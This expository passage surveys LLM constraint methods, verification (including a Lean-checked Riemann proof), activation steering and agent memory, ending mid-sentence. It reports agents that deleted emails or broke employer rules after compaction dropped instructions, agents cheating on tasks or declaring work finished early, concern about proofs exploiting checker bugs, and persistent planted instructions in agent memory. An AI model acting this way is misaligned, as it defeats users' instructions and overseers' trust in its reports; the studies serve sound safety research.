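Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed running several drafts side by side. In each round, the software extends every draft by one token under the mask and multiplies the draft's weight by the share of probability the mask allowed. It then copies high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones. In the example, if there are ten drafts, on average nine start with A and one starts with B. At the second token, the mask allows 0.1 of the probability after A and 0.9 after B. The nine A drafts then have a combined weight of 0.9, the same as the single B draft, which is the correct balance. But about 35% of the time, none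 of the ten drafts starts with B, so B1 can't appear.

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added checks that are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, such as simulating a plan. They tested ten drafts from models with 8 billion weights on three tasks: stating a planning goal in a formal language, designing drug-like molecules and writing database queries.

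| Method | Goals, correct | Molecules, quality from 0 to 1 | Queries, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 6.3% | 0.13 | 53.1% |
| Masking | 8.6% | 0.19 | 55.9% |
| Masking, then checking finished drafts | 28.9% | 0.39 | 58.1% |
| Masking with checks and resampling along the way | 41.9% | 0.58 | 62.0% |

Correcting the distortion alone added about four points on queries and nothing on planning goals. The extra checks produced much larger gains on goals and molecules. Loula and colleagues conclude that the distortion may be less serious in these formal tasks than in ordinary prose. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but generating ten drafts takes roughly ten times the model's computation. The full method still got more than half of the planning goals wrong, even though the mask enforced the grammar throughout.

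### Generating many answers and checking them

For many tasks it is easier to check a finished answer than to control how the model writes it. A system can sample many candidates and keep one that a verifier accepts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is 5%, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. The algebra is the same as in LeCun's formula, but here the exponential helps the model by shrinking the chance that every attempt fails.

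The formula applies to one problem at a time. If a model solves half its problems with probability 10% and can never solve the other half, its average success rate is 5%, but no number of attempts will solve more than half of them. Longer answers also take far more attempts. If each token has a 1% chance of an error the model can't recover from, a correct 1,000-token answer would take about 23,000 attempts on average, and a 10,000-token answer more than 10⁴³. A system that writes long outputs therefore has to check them in parts, or vote at each step as MAKER did.

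The verifier can also be wrong. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

α = (1 − p) f / (p + (1 − p) f)

If f is 2% and the model is right half the time, about 2% of accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 28% if the model is right 5% of the time, and to 95% if it is right once in 1,000. So the answers that the same verifier accepts are far less reliable on harder problems. This α is the quantity in Liu and colleagues' bound for long chains of checked steps. Extra attempts do not lower it if the system keeps the first answer that passes.

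If the model can't solve a problem, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. To keep α at 1% when p is one in 1,000, the verifier could accept only about one in 100,000 wrong answers. Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so a larger N also creates more chances to find an answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

### The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

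In mathematics, verifiers can strictly check even extremely long outputs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of this kind goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

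If a system made an average of one uncorrected error per million lines, and the errors were independent, its chance of writing 17 million correct lines would be about 4 in 100 million. A Lean proof doesn't have to be right on the first attempt, because Lean checks each lemma separately. When one fails, the author can repair it and keep the rest.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds. The hypothesis was stated correctly, since the statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof.

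Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports further checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Even this verifier can certify the wrong theorem if someone states the intended one incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. The post also looks at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the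 code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did. For some theorems, a reader has to check thousands of lines of definitions to know what the code proves.

The checking software can also contain errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a 2026 spike in bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof must pass, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Using several independent checkers reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two checkers, one of them written by Breitner, have a mathematical guarantee, resting on set theory, that they never accept an invalid proof, and both accepted Alpöge's proof.

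Mathematicians can therefore be confident that the proof is correct before they fully understand it. Rubinstein's readable account, a 265-page working draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The proof also shows that a system built around an autoregressive model can produce an extremely long output that meets a hard constraint on truth. But the guarantee comes from Lean and applies only when the question can be stated in formal logic. No one knows how to do that for most questions people ask, such as whether a summary is fair.

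### Steering the model from inside

Activation steering works on the model's internal activity instead of its text. It changes the running total that the layers build up, which is a long list of numbers. To make a model more concise, for instance, researchers record these numbers on prompts that call for concise writing and on prompts that discourage it, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives a direction v. As the model writes, the software adds a scaled copy of v at a chosen layer:

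h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the running total at that layer, n adjusts for the usual size of the numbers there, and α is now the strength of the push. This is a soft constraint, and the text degenerates if α is too large.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested activation steering on 67 behaviours in three open models with 4 billion to 12 billion weights. A separate model scored every output on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 on two of the models and for 47 on the third. Steering one behaviour also changed between 22 and 33 others on average, and the median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

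Some side effects would be hard to guess. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two steering directions, which developers often use to judge the risk, can't predict this difference because it is the same both ways. The best similarity measure explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the direction for refusing requests was also no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged. Ong and colleagues did better by modelling how a change spreads through the layers. They correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the side effects their method flagged.

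Researchers also have trouble predicting whether a direction will work. *SteerCheck* (2026) summarises earlier findings that steering often fails when prompts change and that results vary by model and method. In tests on 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a bigger gap between positive and negative examples did not improve steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identified a more useful sign, how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples point in the same direction.

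Steering can also make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to the intended one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this effect when adding directions taken from the difference between a model and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow task.

### Whether the result is still a language model

LeCun does not regard a model with search as a pure language model. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that search needs one component to propose steps and another to evaluate them, so that the system can drop bad branches before the number of branches grows too large. He traces the idea to the 1960s.

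By that definition, the Riemann proof does not contradict his claim about pure language models, since the guarantee came from outside the model. But the claim then covers less than his slides suggest. According to his slides, the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", and it would be odd to call adding a mask or proof checker a major redesign, since it changes neither the model's weights nor the way it writes.

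LeCun has long favoured energy-based models, which give a whole text a single score, called its energy, that is lower for better texts. In *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) describes Lean's kernel as a hand-written energy function because it checks a complete proof and in effect assigns zero energy if the proof is valid and infinite energy if it is not. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with a verifier and those without one.

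Scoring a whole text avoids committing to it token by token, but makes generating text harder. To turn the scores, called energies, into probabilities, a computer has to add up a term for every possible text. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of T tokens, that is Vᵀ terms, compared with V × T for an autoregressive model.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that each kind of model has an exact equivalent of the other kind. If r is the energy-based model's score for adding a token (here a higher score is better), the equivalent autoregressive model gives the token the score

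q(text, token) = r(text, token) + V(text + token)

where V is now the logarithm of the combined weight of all possible endings. In the example with A and B, let r be the logarithm of the model's own probability, and give every text that ends in 0 an extremely low score. V is then almost exactly log 0.1 after A and log 0.9 after B, which are the logarithms of the chances of success that masking ignores. A network that had learned q would write A1 and B1 equally often with no outside help. So writing one token at a time does not, in principle, stop a model from taking the ending into account.

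The same result applies to post-training. The ideal model π* under penalised reinforcement learning is an energy-based model, and training fits an autoregressive model to it.

The equivalence is much less useful in practice. The number of steps needed to convert an autoregressive model to an energy-based one grows linearly with the length of the text, but the number for the reverse conversion grows exponentially. Training a network directly avoids the reverse conversion, but the network must then learn to estimate the value of every possible ending from the earlier text alone. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show how hard this is to learn. They prove that if the largest error in any score is ε, the KL divergence between the two models is at most 2Tε, where T is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, that limit is 20, which is too loose to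 guarantee that the models behave alike. Their experiments supported the theory but used tiny models with short texts and small vocabularies. The theorem also covers only models that give every output some probability, so a hard constraint still needs a mask or a verifier.

Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that LeCun, after the Riemann proof, called an AI that still can't drive an odd sort of superintelligence. A driving system has no equivalent of Lean to certify a turn before making it, because the turn's safety depends on what other people on the road do next.

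## Memory kept as text in the context window and in outside stores

The rules Lean enforces are part of its program, so they are the same every time it runs. A rule that a user types into a conversation lasts only as long as that conversation unless other software saves it and supplies it again.

### How the context window works as memory

For every token in the window, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is a kind of label, and the value is what the token contributes. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query, and compares it with every key. Each comparison gives a score. If the relevant token has the score s* and every other token j has the score sⱼ, the relevant token's share of the attention is

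a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

The layer adds up the values, weighted by these shares, and uses the total in the rest of its calculation.

If the relevant token scores 8 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score zero, the relevant token gets 75% of the attention, since e⁸ is about 2,981. Adding another 1,000 irrelevant tokens would reduce that to 60%, but adding two tokens that score 8 instead would reduce it to 30%.

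The software stores the keys and values so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. As Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Recall to Forgetting*, it discards this cache when the interaction ends, so it has to put the earlier text back in the window if the user returns the next day.

### Accuracy in long contexts

Some context windows now hold a million tokens, but models usually become less accurate long before the window is full. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Most models also made up more answers about things the documents never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B made up such answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

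A longer text also tends to contain more material that resembles the answer. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) separated the effect of this material from the effect of length. Five small models each had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and repeat the number. For four of the five, surrounding the sentence with random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence barely reduced accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B was still at least 96% accurate at 32,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when Liu filled the same space with sentences of the same form.

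Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code. The share of attention left on the original sentence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while length explained at most 8%.

But nothing in these texts marks one code as the right one. With one rival code, even a perfect reader would have to guess and would be right half the time. The 32,000-token texts contained about 50 rivals on average. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of 67% with one near-identical decoy and 33% with two, not far from the 50% and 33% that guessing would give. These experiments are therefore better evidence about contradictory text than about a weakness of the models. They matter for memory because a model also has to guess when its store is full of undated, contradictory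 notes.

Whole documents can also draw attention away from one another. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), making 10 of 100 distracting documents seriously misleading cut attention to the document with the answer by 76%. Filtering out misleading documents afterwards usually helped little, because even a few remaining ones caused most of the harm.

Length alone can lower accuracy. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Liu found that padding with blank space to 4,096 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while ordinary neutral text lowered it by less than two percentage points. Cutting the text does not reliably help. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that plain cutting and removing only irrelevant material sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether less context helps.

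In October 2026, Serval tested how extra text affects a running count, using the ledger task in which Qwen3-8B kept count without error for 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and in one set of runs it was wrong on 63% of lines. The extra text hardly affected the model's work on the current record, which was adding two numbers and copying a code. The model made errors in that work in fewer than 1% of steps with or without the extra text.

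The previous count was in the window throughout, so having information in context does not ensure that a model uses it correctly. In a shorter test, the irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. There were no errors when the exact current count was stated before each message, but neutral text of the same length did not help. The result comes from one small model on one artificial task, and the experimenter supplied the correct count, so a real system would need its own reliable source for it.

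### Saving text outside the window

An outside memory saves text and puts it back in the context window when it is needed. The model or a program selects what to save, which might be the whole conversation or a short note such as "user lives in Leeds". The software then stores that text in a file or database, ideally with its date and source.

When a new request arrives, the system searches the store. Keyword search favours notes that share unusual words with the request. Similarity search uses a network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the directions in which the lists point. For a request q and a note m,

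similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

where q · m is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bars give each list's length as a vector. Texts with similar meanings usually score highly, so "Which trains stop near my home?" can match the note about Leeds without sharing a word with it. The system then places the highest-ranked notes in the context window. It also has to replace notes that go out of date and delete those that nobody should use again.

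*MemGPT* (2023) let the model manage its own memory. The idea came from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGPT's three tiers: the context window, a searchable record of all past messages, and an archive for documents and long-term knowledge. The model moved text between them by calling functions. When the window overflowed, MemGPT wrote a new summary from the old summary and the messages it was removing (*The Root Theorem of Context Engineering*, 2026). Such a system fails if the model archives a fact and nothing left in the window prompts it to search for that fact.

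The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 also rely on summaries. When a session nears the limit of the window, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the conversation and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual method in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The software typically compacts when the window is 90% to 95% full, although *Slipstream* (2026) reports that many systems do so much earlier to avoid the loss of accuracy in long contexts. Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results without summarising everything, and Cursor uses reinforcement learning to train its coding model to write summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything a summary omits is unavailable to the model in later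 steps.

Files can preserve some of what a summary loses. A coding agent can save plans, progress notes and finished work to disk and read them again after compaction or in a new session. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic introduced lasting progress records after its coding agents declared projects finished too early. Assistants for individual users may instead keep a profile, a short list of facts and preferences that they load in every conversation. Loading the profile avoids the risk that a search will miss something important, but the system may drop or garble an entry each time it rewrites the profile.

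### A corrected allergy

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they are allergic to peanuts. In June, while asking for help with a letter to an insurer, they mention that new tests show they are allergic to sesame, not peanuts. The store keeps notes of both remarks. In September the user asks for a quick noodle sauce. A good answer may include peanut butter but must leave out sesame oil.

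The first error could happen in June. The allergy came up during another task, so the system might save nothing about it, or save only that peanuts are safe. If the system doesn't write down "sesame", no later step can recover it.

If a system saves the notes "allergic to peanuts" and "allergic to sesame" without dates, and one was meant to correct the other, the model cannot tell which came later. A summary might also merge them into "allergic to peanuts and sesame", which is wrong but safe, since it still includes the real allergy.

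The search can fail even when the notes are accurate. A request for noodle sauce doesn't mention allergies, so notes about the user's favourite noodle dishes may rank higher than those about allergies. If the request mentions peanut butter, the search may return only the March note. The model might then replace the peanut butter with tahini, which is made from sesame.

Even with both notes in the window, the model may follow the older one, especially if the window holds several copies of it and only one correction. The answering model may also rely on its weights instead of the store. *CMI-Mem* (2026), whose benchmark plants false facts in memory, warns that the model may detect the conflict and give the real-world answer.

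Replacing the March note with the June one can leave other stored text out of date. In April, for example, the assistant may have saved a weekly meal plan that avoids peanuts and uses tahini. That plan is now dangerous, but no new note refers to it. Deleting the March note would also leave the assistant unable to explain why it used to avoid peanuts. The system can instead keep the note with its date and mark it as superseded, unless the user wants the information gone. In that case, the system has to delete the note and remove the information from every summary and profile.

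### How well memory systems do on tests

The two usual benchmarks for memory across sessions are LoCoMo (2024) and *LongMemEval* (2024). LoCoMo has ten long conversations and 1,986 questions about single facts, facts spread over several sessions, and the order of events. *LongMemEval* also tests whether an assistant uses the new version of a fact that has changed, and whether it declines to answer questions about things the user never mentioned. It has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens on average, according to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026).

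Scores on the LoCoMo and LongMemEval benchmarks are now high. In August 2026, *LycheeMemory V2*, which saves conversations in segments grouped by meaning, reached 89% on LoCoMo and 92% on the standard version of LongMemEval.

The LoCoMo score covers only 1,540 questions because *LycheeMemory V2*, like most other papers, leaves out the 446 adversarial ones. According to *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), those questions mainly test whether a system can tell that it has no answer, and most of the systems in the comparison do not support that. A high LoCoMo score therefore does not show that an assistant will say so when a user never mentioned something. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) notes that LoCoMo also does little to test changed facts. The paper reports a gain of about 23% on LongMemEval's questions about time from arranging memories along a timeline.

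Uddin and colleagues found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's depend on no more than two earlier sessions. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates a week, a month or a quarter of conversations in which people change their minds and cancel plans. In the quarterly version, a question depends on 28 sessions on average. The scoring also penalises outdated information. If P is the share of required facts in an answer, A is the share of outdated facts it correctly leaves out, and λ is the share of the checks that concern outdated facts, then

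score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

An answer that includes all three required facts but also the one outdated fact it should have left out scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75. This is lenient for something like an allergy, where one outdated fact could make the whole answer useless.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three memory systems and for GPT-5.2, which received as much of the history as fit in its context window.

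| System | Recalling facts, week → quarter | Recommending, week → quarter | Reasoning, week → quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 72 → 41 | 35 → 35 | 2 → 5 |
| LangMem | 71 → 39 | 49 → 34 | 30 → 11 |
| MemoBase | 44 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 18 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 → 23 | 55 → 53 | 5 → 1 |

The memory systems were much better at recalling facts over a week, but lost much of that advantage over a quarter. They also relied more on outdated facts as their stores grew. Uddin and colleagues read 25 wrong recommendations and traced 16 to preferences the user had since dropped. They also read 25 reasoning errors, all of which involved missing information, such as a few of the expenses needed to calculate the remaining budget. All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so a stronger model might do better with the same notes.

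Gao and colleagues tested questions whose answers are not in any one note. One asks how many of an employee's business trips go outside her home country. The system has to find where she is based, the destination of every trip and the country of each city. If a later message moves one hotel booking to a city in her own country, the answer changes, even though the message doesn't mention the count.

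The four memory systems answered between 30% and 48% of such questions correctly, while plain keyword search over the original messages reached 58%. The same answering model reached 80% when given the whole history and 96% when given only the relevant messages. On LongMemEval, however, one of the four systems, Mem0, had beaten keyword search by 84% to 79%. The systems usually still held the missing information but had not retrieved it for the larger question. When the researchers asked directly for a missing piece, such as where the employee was based, the system could often supply it.

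The memory systems had even more trouble with information that changed. They updated their answer 82% of the time when a new message stated the new answer, but 41% of the time when the change had to be inferred from other information, as with the hotel booking or the April meal plan.

Other tests cover work instead of conversation. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) test what an agent has learned from up to 500 recorded sessions on shopping, forum and office websites. The questions cover page layouts, procedures and recurring faults, and some contain a false assumption that the agent must notice. Leading models without the records scored at most 14%. The best existing retrieval system scored 48.5%, and a standard coding agent that searched the records as files scored 69.3%. The researchers' own version, which gave the coding agent instructions and search scripts, scored 74.9%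 on histories of 25 million tokens and 70.1% on histories of 115 million, according to the conference version of the paper. Searching files was slow, taking the standard coding agent about three minutes per question, but the scores suggest that a capable model with ordinary search tools can do better than a specialised memory system.

An agent can also answer correctly and still act wrongly, so *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) grades agents on what they have changed by the end of a task, including whether they acted on the latest value of a fact.

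### Whether memory helps with control

Memory should make a model easier to control, because software can load a user's standing rules at the start of every session. In a long session, though, the rules and the work share a limited context window, and compaction can remove the rules.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions when sent a message such as "continue", and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

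Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction into about 100,000 tokens of other material in their larger tests. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained in the summary. These tests were hard because the instruction often had nothing to do with the surrounding text and most of the summarising models were small. But no method kept more than 29% of the constraints that already occurred in real software tasks.

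Leading models in real use do better, though they still lose rules. Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions between people and Claude Code and found that 81% of users' requirements survived the next summary. The summaries lost only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent can recover a description of the product from its own files, but an instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation.

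Losses also add up over repeated summaries, because each summary starts from the previous one. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary had lost 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. If every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first, only about 3% of the rules would have been left after ten summaries, but about 36% were left. Much of the difference probably comes from variation between models, since Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary on average and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. The agents that cheated had started doing so before their first summary, so losing the rules did not cause the cheating.

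*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows more directly that losing a rule changes what agents do. Seven models received rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later requests that would break them. With the rule in context, no model broke it in any run. After one compaction, the models broke the rule 30% of the time. The rate was 38% when the summary left out the rule and zero when the summary kept it.

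Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations rose most for company policies, by 50 percentage points, compared with six for safety rules that the models' training already supported. Post-training therefore protects general rules, while rules specific to one employer or user depend on the context window.

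Developers can avoid this loss by keeping rules out of the material they summarise. In Chen's study, violations did not rise after compaction when the rule was in the system message, which many systems preserve. Copying the rule back into the context after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, also brought violations to zero. Wang and colleagues had a separate component extract users' instructions and append them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the instructions. Because a program can copy text exactly, it can guarantee that a known rule is in the window. This makes the rule's presence a hard constraint, but the model's obedience to it remains a soft one, as the 13 sessions with deleted emails show.

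Agents can also restate rules themselves. In *Memory in the Loop* (2026), early instructions fell outside a deliberately short window. Models that repeated all five instructions in every reply kept all five in each of 20 runs. Models with tools for saving and retrieving facts kept 3.6 to 4.8 on average because they did not always retrieve what they had saved. The store itself never lost a fact. Telling a model that its window was short made no difference when it had no way to act on that information.

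Repeating rules may cause other errors. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, every run made an error in recognising duplicates within 25 steps, whereas no run without the repetition did so that early. The test had only 12 runs with repetition, all on a small model, but the result is a reason to repeat a few important rules rather than a whole manual.

Some constraints are harder to preserve because nobody stated them as rules. A user who has said they are saving for a house may expect an assistant not to suggest an expensive holiday. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) tested whether answers stay consistent with such earlier remarks. It found that this consistency collapsed as conversations grew longer, while recall of simple facts held up.

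### False and hostile notes

A memory can also preserve something that was never true. The model may save its own mistake as a fact and build on it in later sessions, much as self-conditioning spreads mistakes within one conversation. A web page or email may contain text meant to mislead the model. The effect of such text usually ends with the session, but if the system automatically saves the text to an outside memory, it can influence the model for months.

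Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out that this risk grows with use. Suppose each contact with outside material has a one in 10,000 chance of leaving a harmful note that the system may retrieve later. If the contacts are independent and nobody removes the notes, the chance of at least one such note reaches 63% after 10,000 contacts. The actual risk depends on how well the system filters what it saves. In one experiment Xu and colleagues cite, 98% of attempts to plant instructions that lasted across sessions succeeded.

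An advantage of text is that people can inspect it. If a system records where each note came from, it can treat notes from web pages as less reliable, and a user can delete a false note. But a correction may not fix the current session if the model has already repeated the error in its own output. In Serval's tests with irrelevant text, 15 runs lost count and then received a single correct reminder. Five never returned to the right count, and only four returned to it and kept it until the end.

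### Whether notes count as memory

Xu and colleagues argue that notes a model rereads are a memo rather than memory. A person who writes a lesson in a diary must consult the diary to use it, whereas someone who has learned the lesson can apply it anywhere. A model with an outside store starts its thousandth session with the same weights as its first, so if the store is lost, the system loses everything it learned in use.

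Their main theorem describes when this would limit performance. Suppose a field has k basic concepts and each task combines two of them, so there are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible tasks. The store contains solutions to n of them, which the system answers correctly. On the others, the unchanged model uses the retrieved examples and is right with probability at most c. Its overall accuracy is then at most

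n/N + (1 − n/N) × c

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 tasks, one for each pair. If c is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs solutions to at least three quarters of them, or 3,713. A model that learned the underlying rule through training might need far fewer examples, because the number would depend on the rule's complexity rather than the number of pairs.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about c. If the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its window, or someone writes the rule in a note and the model can apply it, c can reach 90% and the disadvantage disappears. A store can also contain programs that the model can run on cases it has never seen. Xu and colleagues accept these points and say that contextual methods do better on some tasks and training on others. They have not compared the two on a leading model with equal computing power.

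Leaving the weights unchanged is an advantage for facts such as an allergy, because the user needs the assistant to find the fact, correct it and, if asked, delete it. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that information stored inside the network is harder to trace to its source and to delete precisely. Xu and colleagues also recommend outside notes for personal, temporary and fast-changing information, and would reserve training for skills that should work without a note.

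An outside store is persistent memory, because its notes outlast the session and the system can revise them, though LeCun is right that the model on its own has none. A stronger objection is that present systems revise their notes badly, missing most changes that nobody states outright. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is how the systems select and maintain their notes, since the same model answered 96% of the questions when it was given the right messages.

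## Memory written into the model's weights

Notes work less well for skills, which LeCun calls procedural memory, than for facts. A coding assistant can save every correction its users make, but a slightly different mistake may not match any of them. A model that learned by changing its weights could apply the lesson to the new mistake too, and the lesson would take up no space in the context window.

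### Why deployed models do not learn from use

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Any feedback they collect goes into a later version.

There are good reasons for this. One set of weights usually serves all users, so anything the model learned from one user, including falsehoods and private details, would reach all the others. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could easily make a model racist. Enough updates from well-meaning users could also make it forget its original training.

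### How new learning destroys old abilities

Training works by gradient descent. The software calculates how the error L on a new example would change if each weight θᵢ rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η × ∂L/∂θᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. The calculation uses only the new example. Old abilities depend on the same weights, and nothing in the formula protects them. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

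Even a network with two weights can lose an old task when it is trained on a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so it correctly performs its old task of turning the input (1, 0) into 1. The new task is to turn (1, 1) into 3. Because both new inputs are 1, training raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is right, but the old one has gone from 1 to 2. The network could have done both tasks with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, but training missed that solution because nothing in the new example favored keeping w₁ at 1.

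*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, sorts the remedies into rehearsal, regularisation and changes to the architecture. Rehearsal mixes old examples with the new ones. Training the small network on both examples together gives the weights 1 and 2. *CLaaS* (2026) notes that when developers no longer have the old data, the model can generate examples to replace it.

Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that old tasks need. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017:

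total loss = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value before the new training, Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old outputs depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the small network the old input has x₂ = 0, so F₂ is zero. The penalty therefore applies to changes in w₁ but not in w₂, and retraining ends with weights of 1 and 2. A large model is much harder to protect, because most of its weights contribute a little to many outputs, and the formula treats each weight separately even though they work in combination. A strong penalty then slows new learning, while a weak one allows damage to the old outputs.

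The most popular change of architecture is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which contain about 65,000 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly, though old abilities can still get worse while it is attached. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

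Developers can also update only a few of the existing weights. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write instructions for which of its layers to update after it reads a passage. Each update changes the model that makes the next choice, so they used reinforcement learning over a whole series of updates.

Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting remains. *CLaaS* cites evidence that it gets worse as language models grow. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about his new company. He credits the ideas behind his group's continual backprop algorithm, which keeps resetting little-used parts of a network so that it can go on learning. The algorithm's best-known results concern networks that lose the ability to learn new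 things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones.

### Editing single facts

Changing one fact need not involve retraining. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", W receives a list of numbers k, the key, and turns it into a second list, Wk, which carries information about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, the software finds a list v that makes the model answer "Rome" and changes the matrix to

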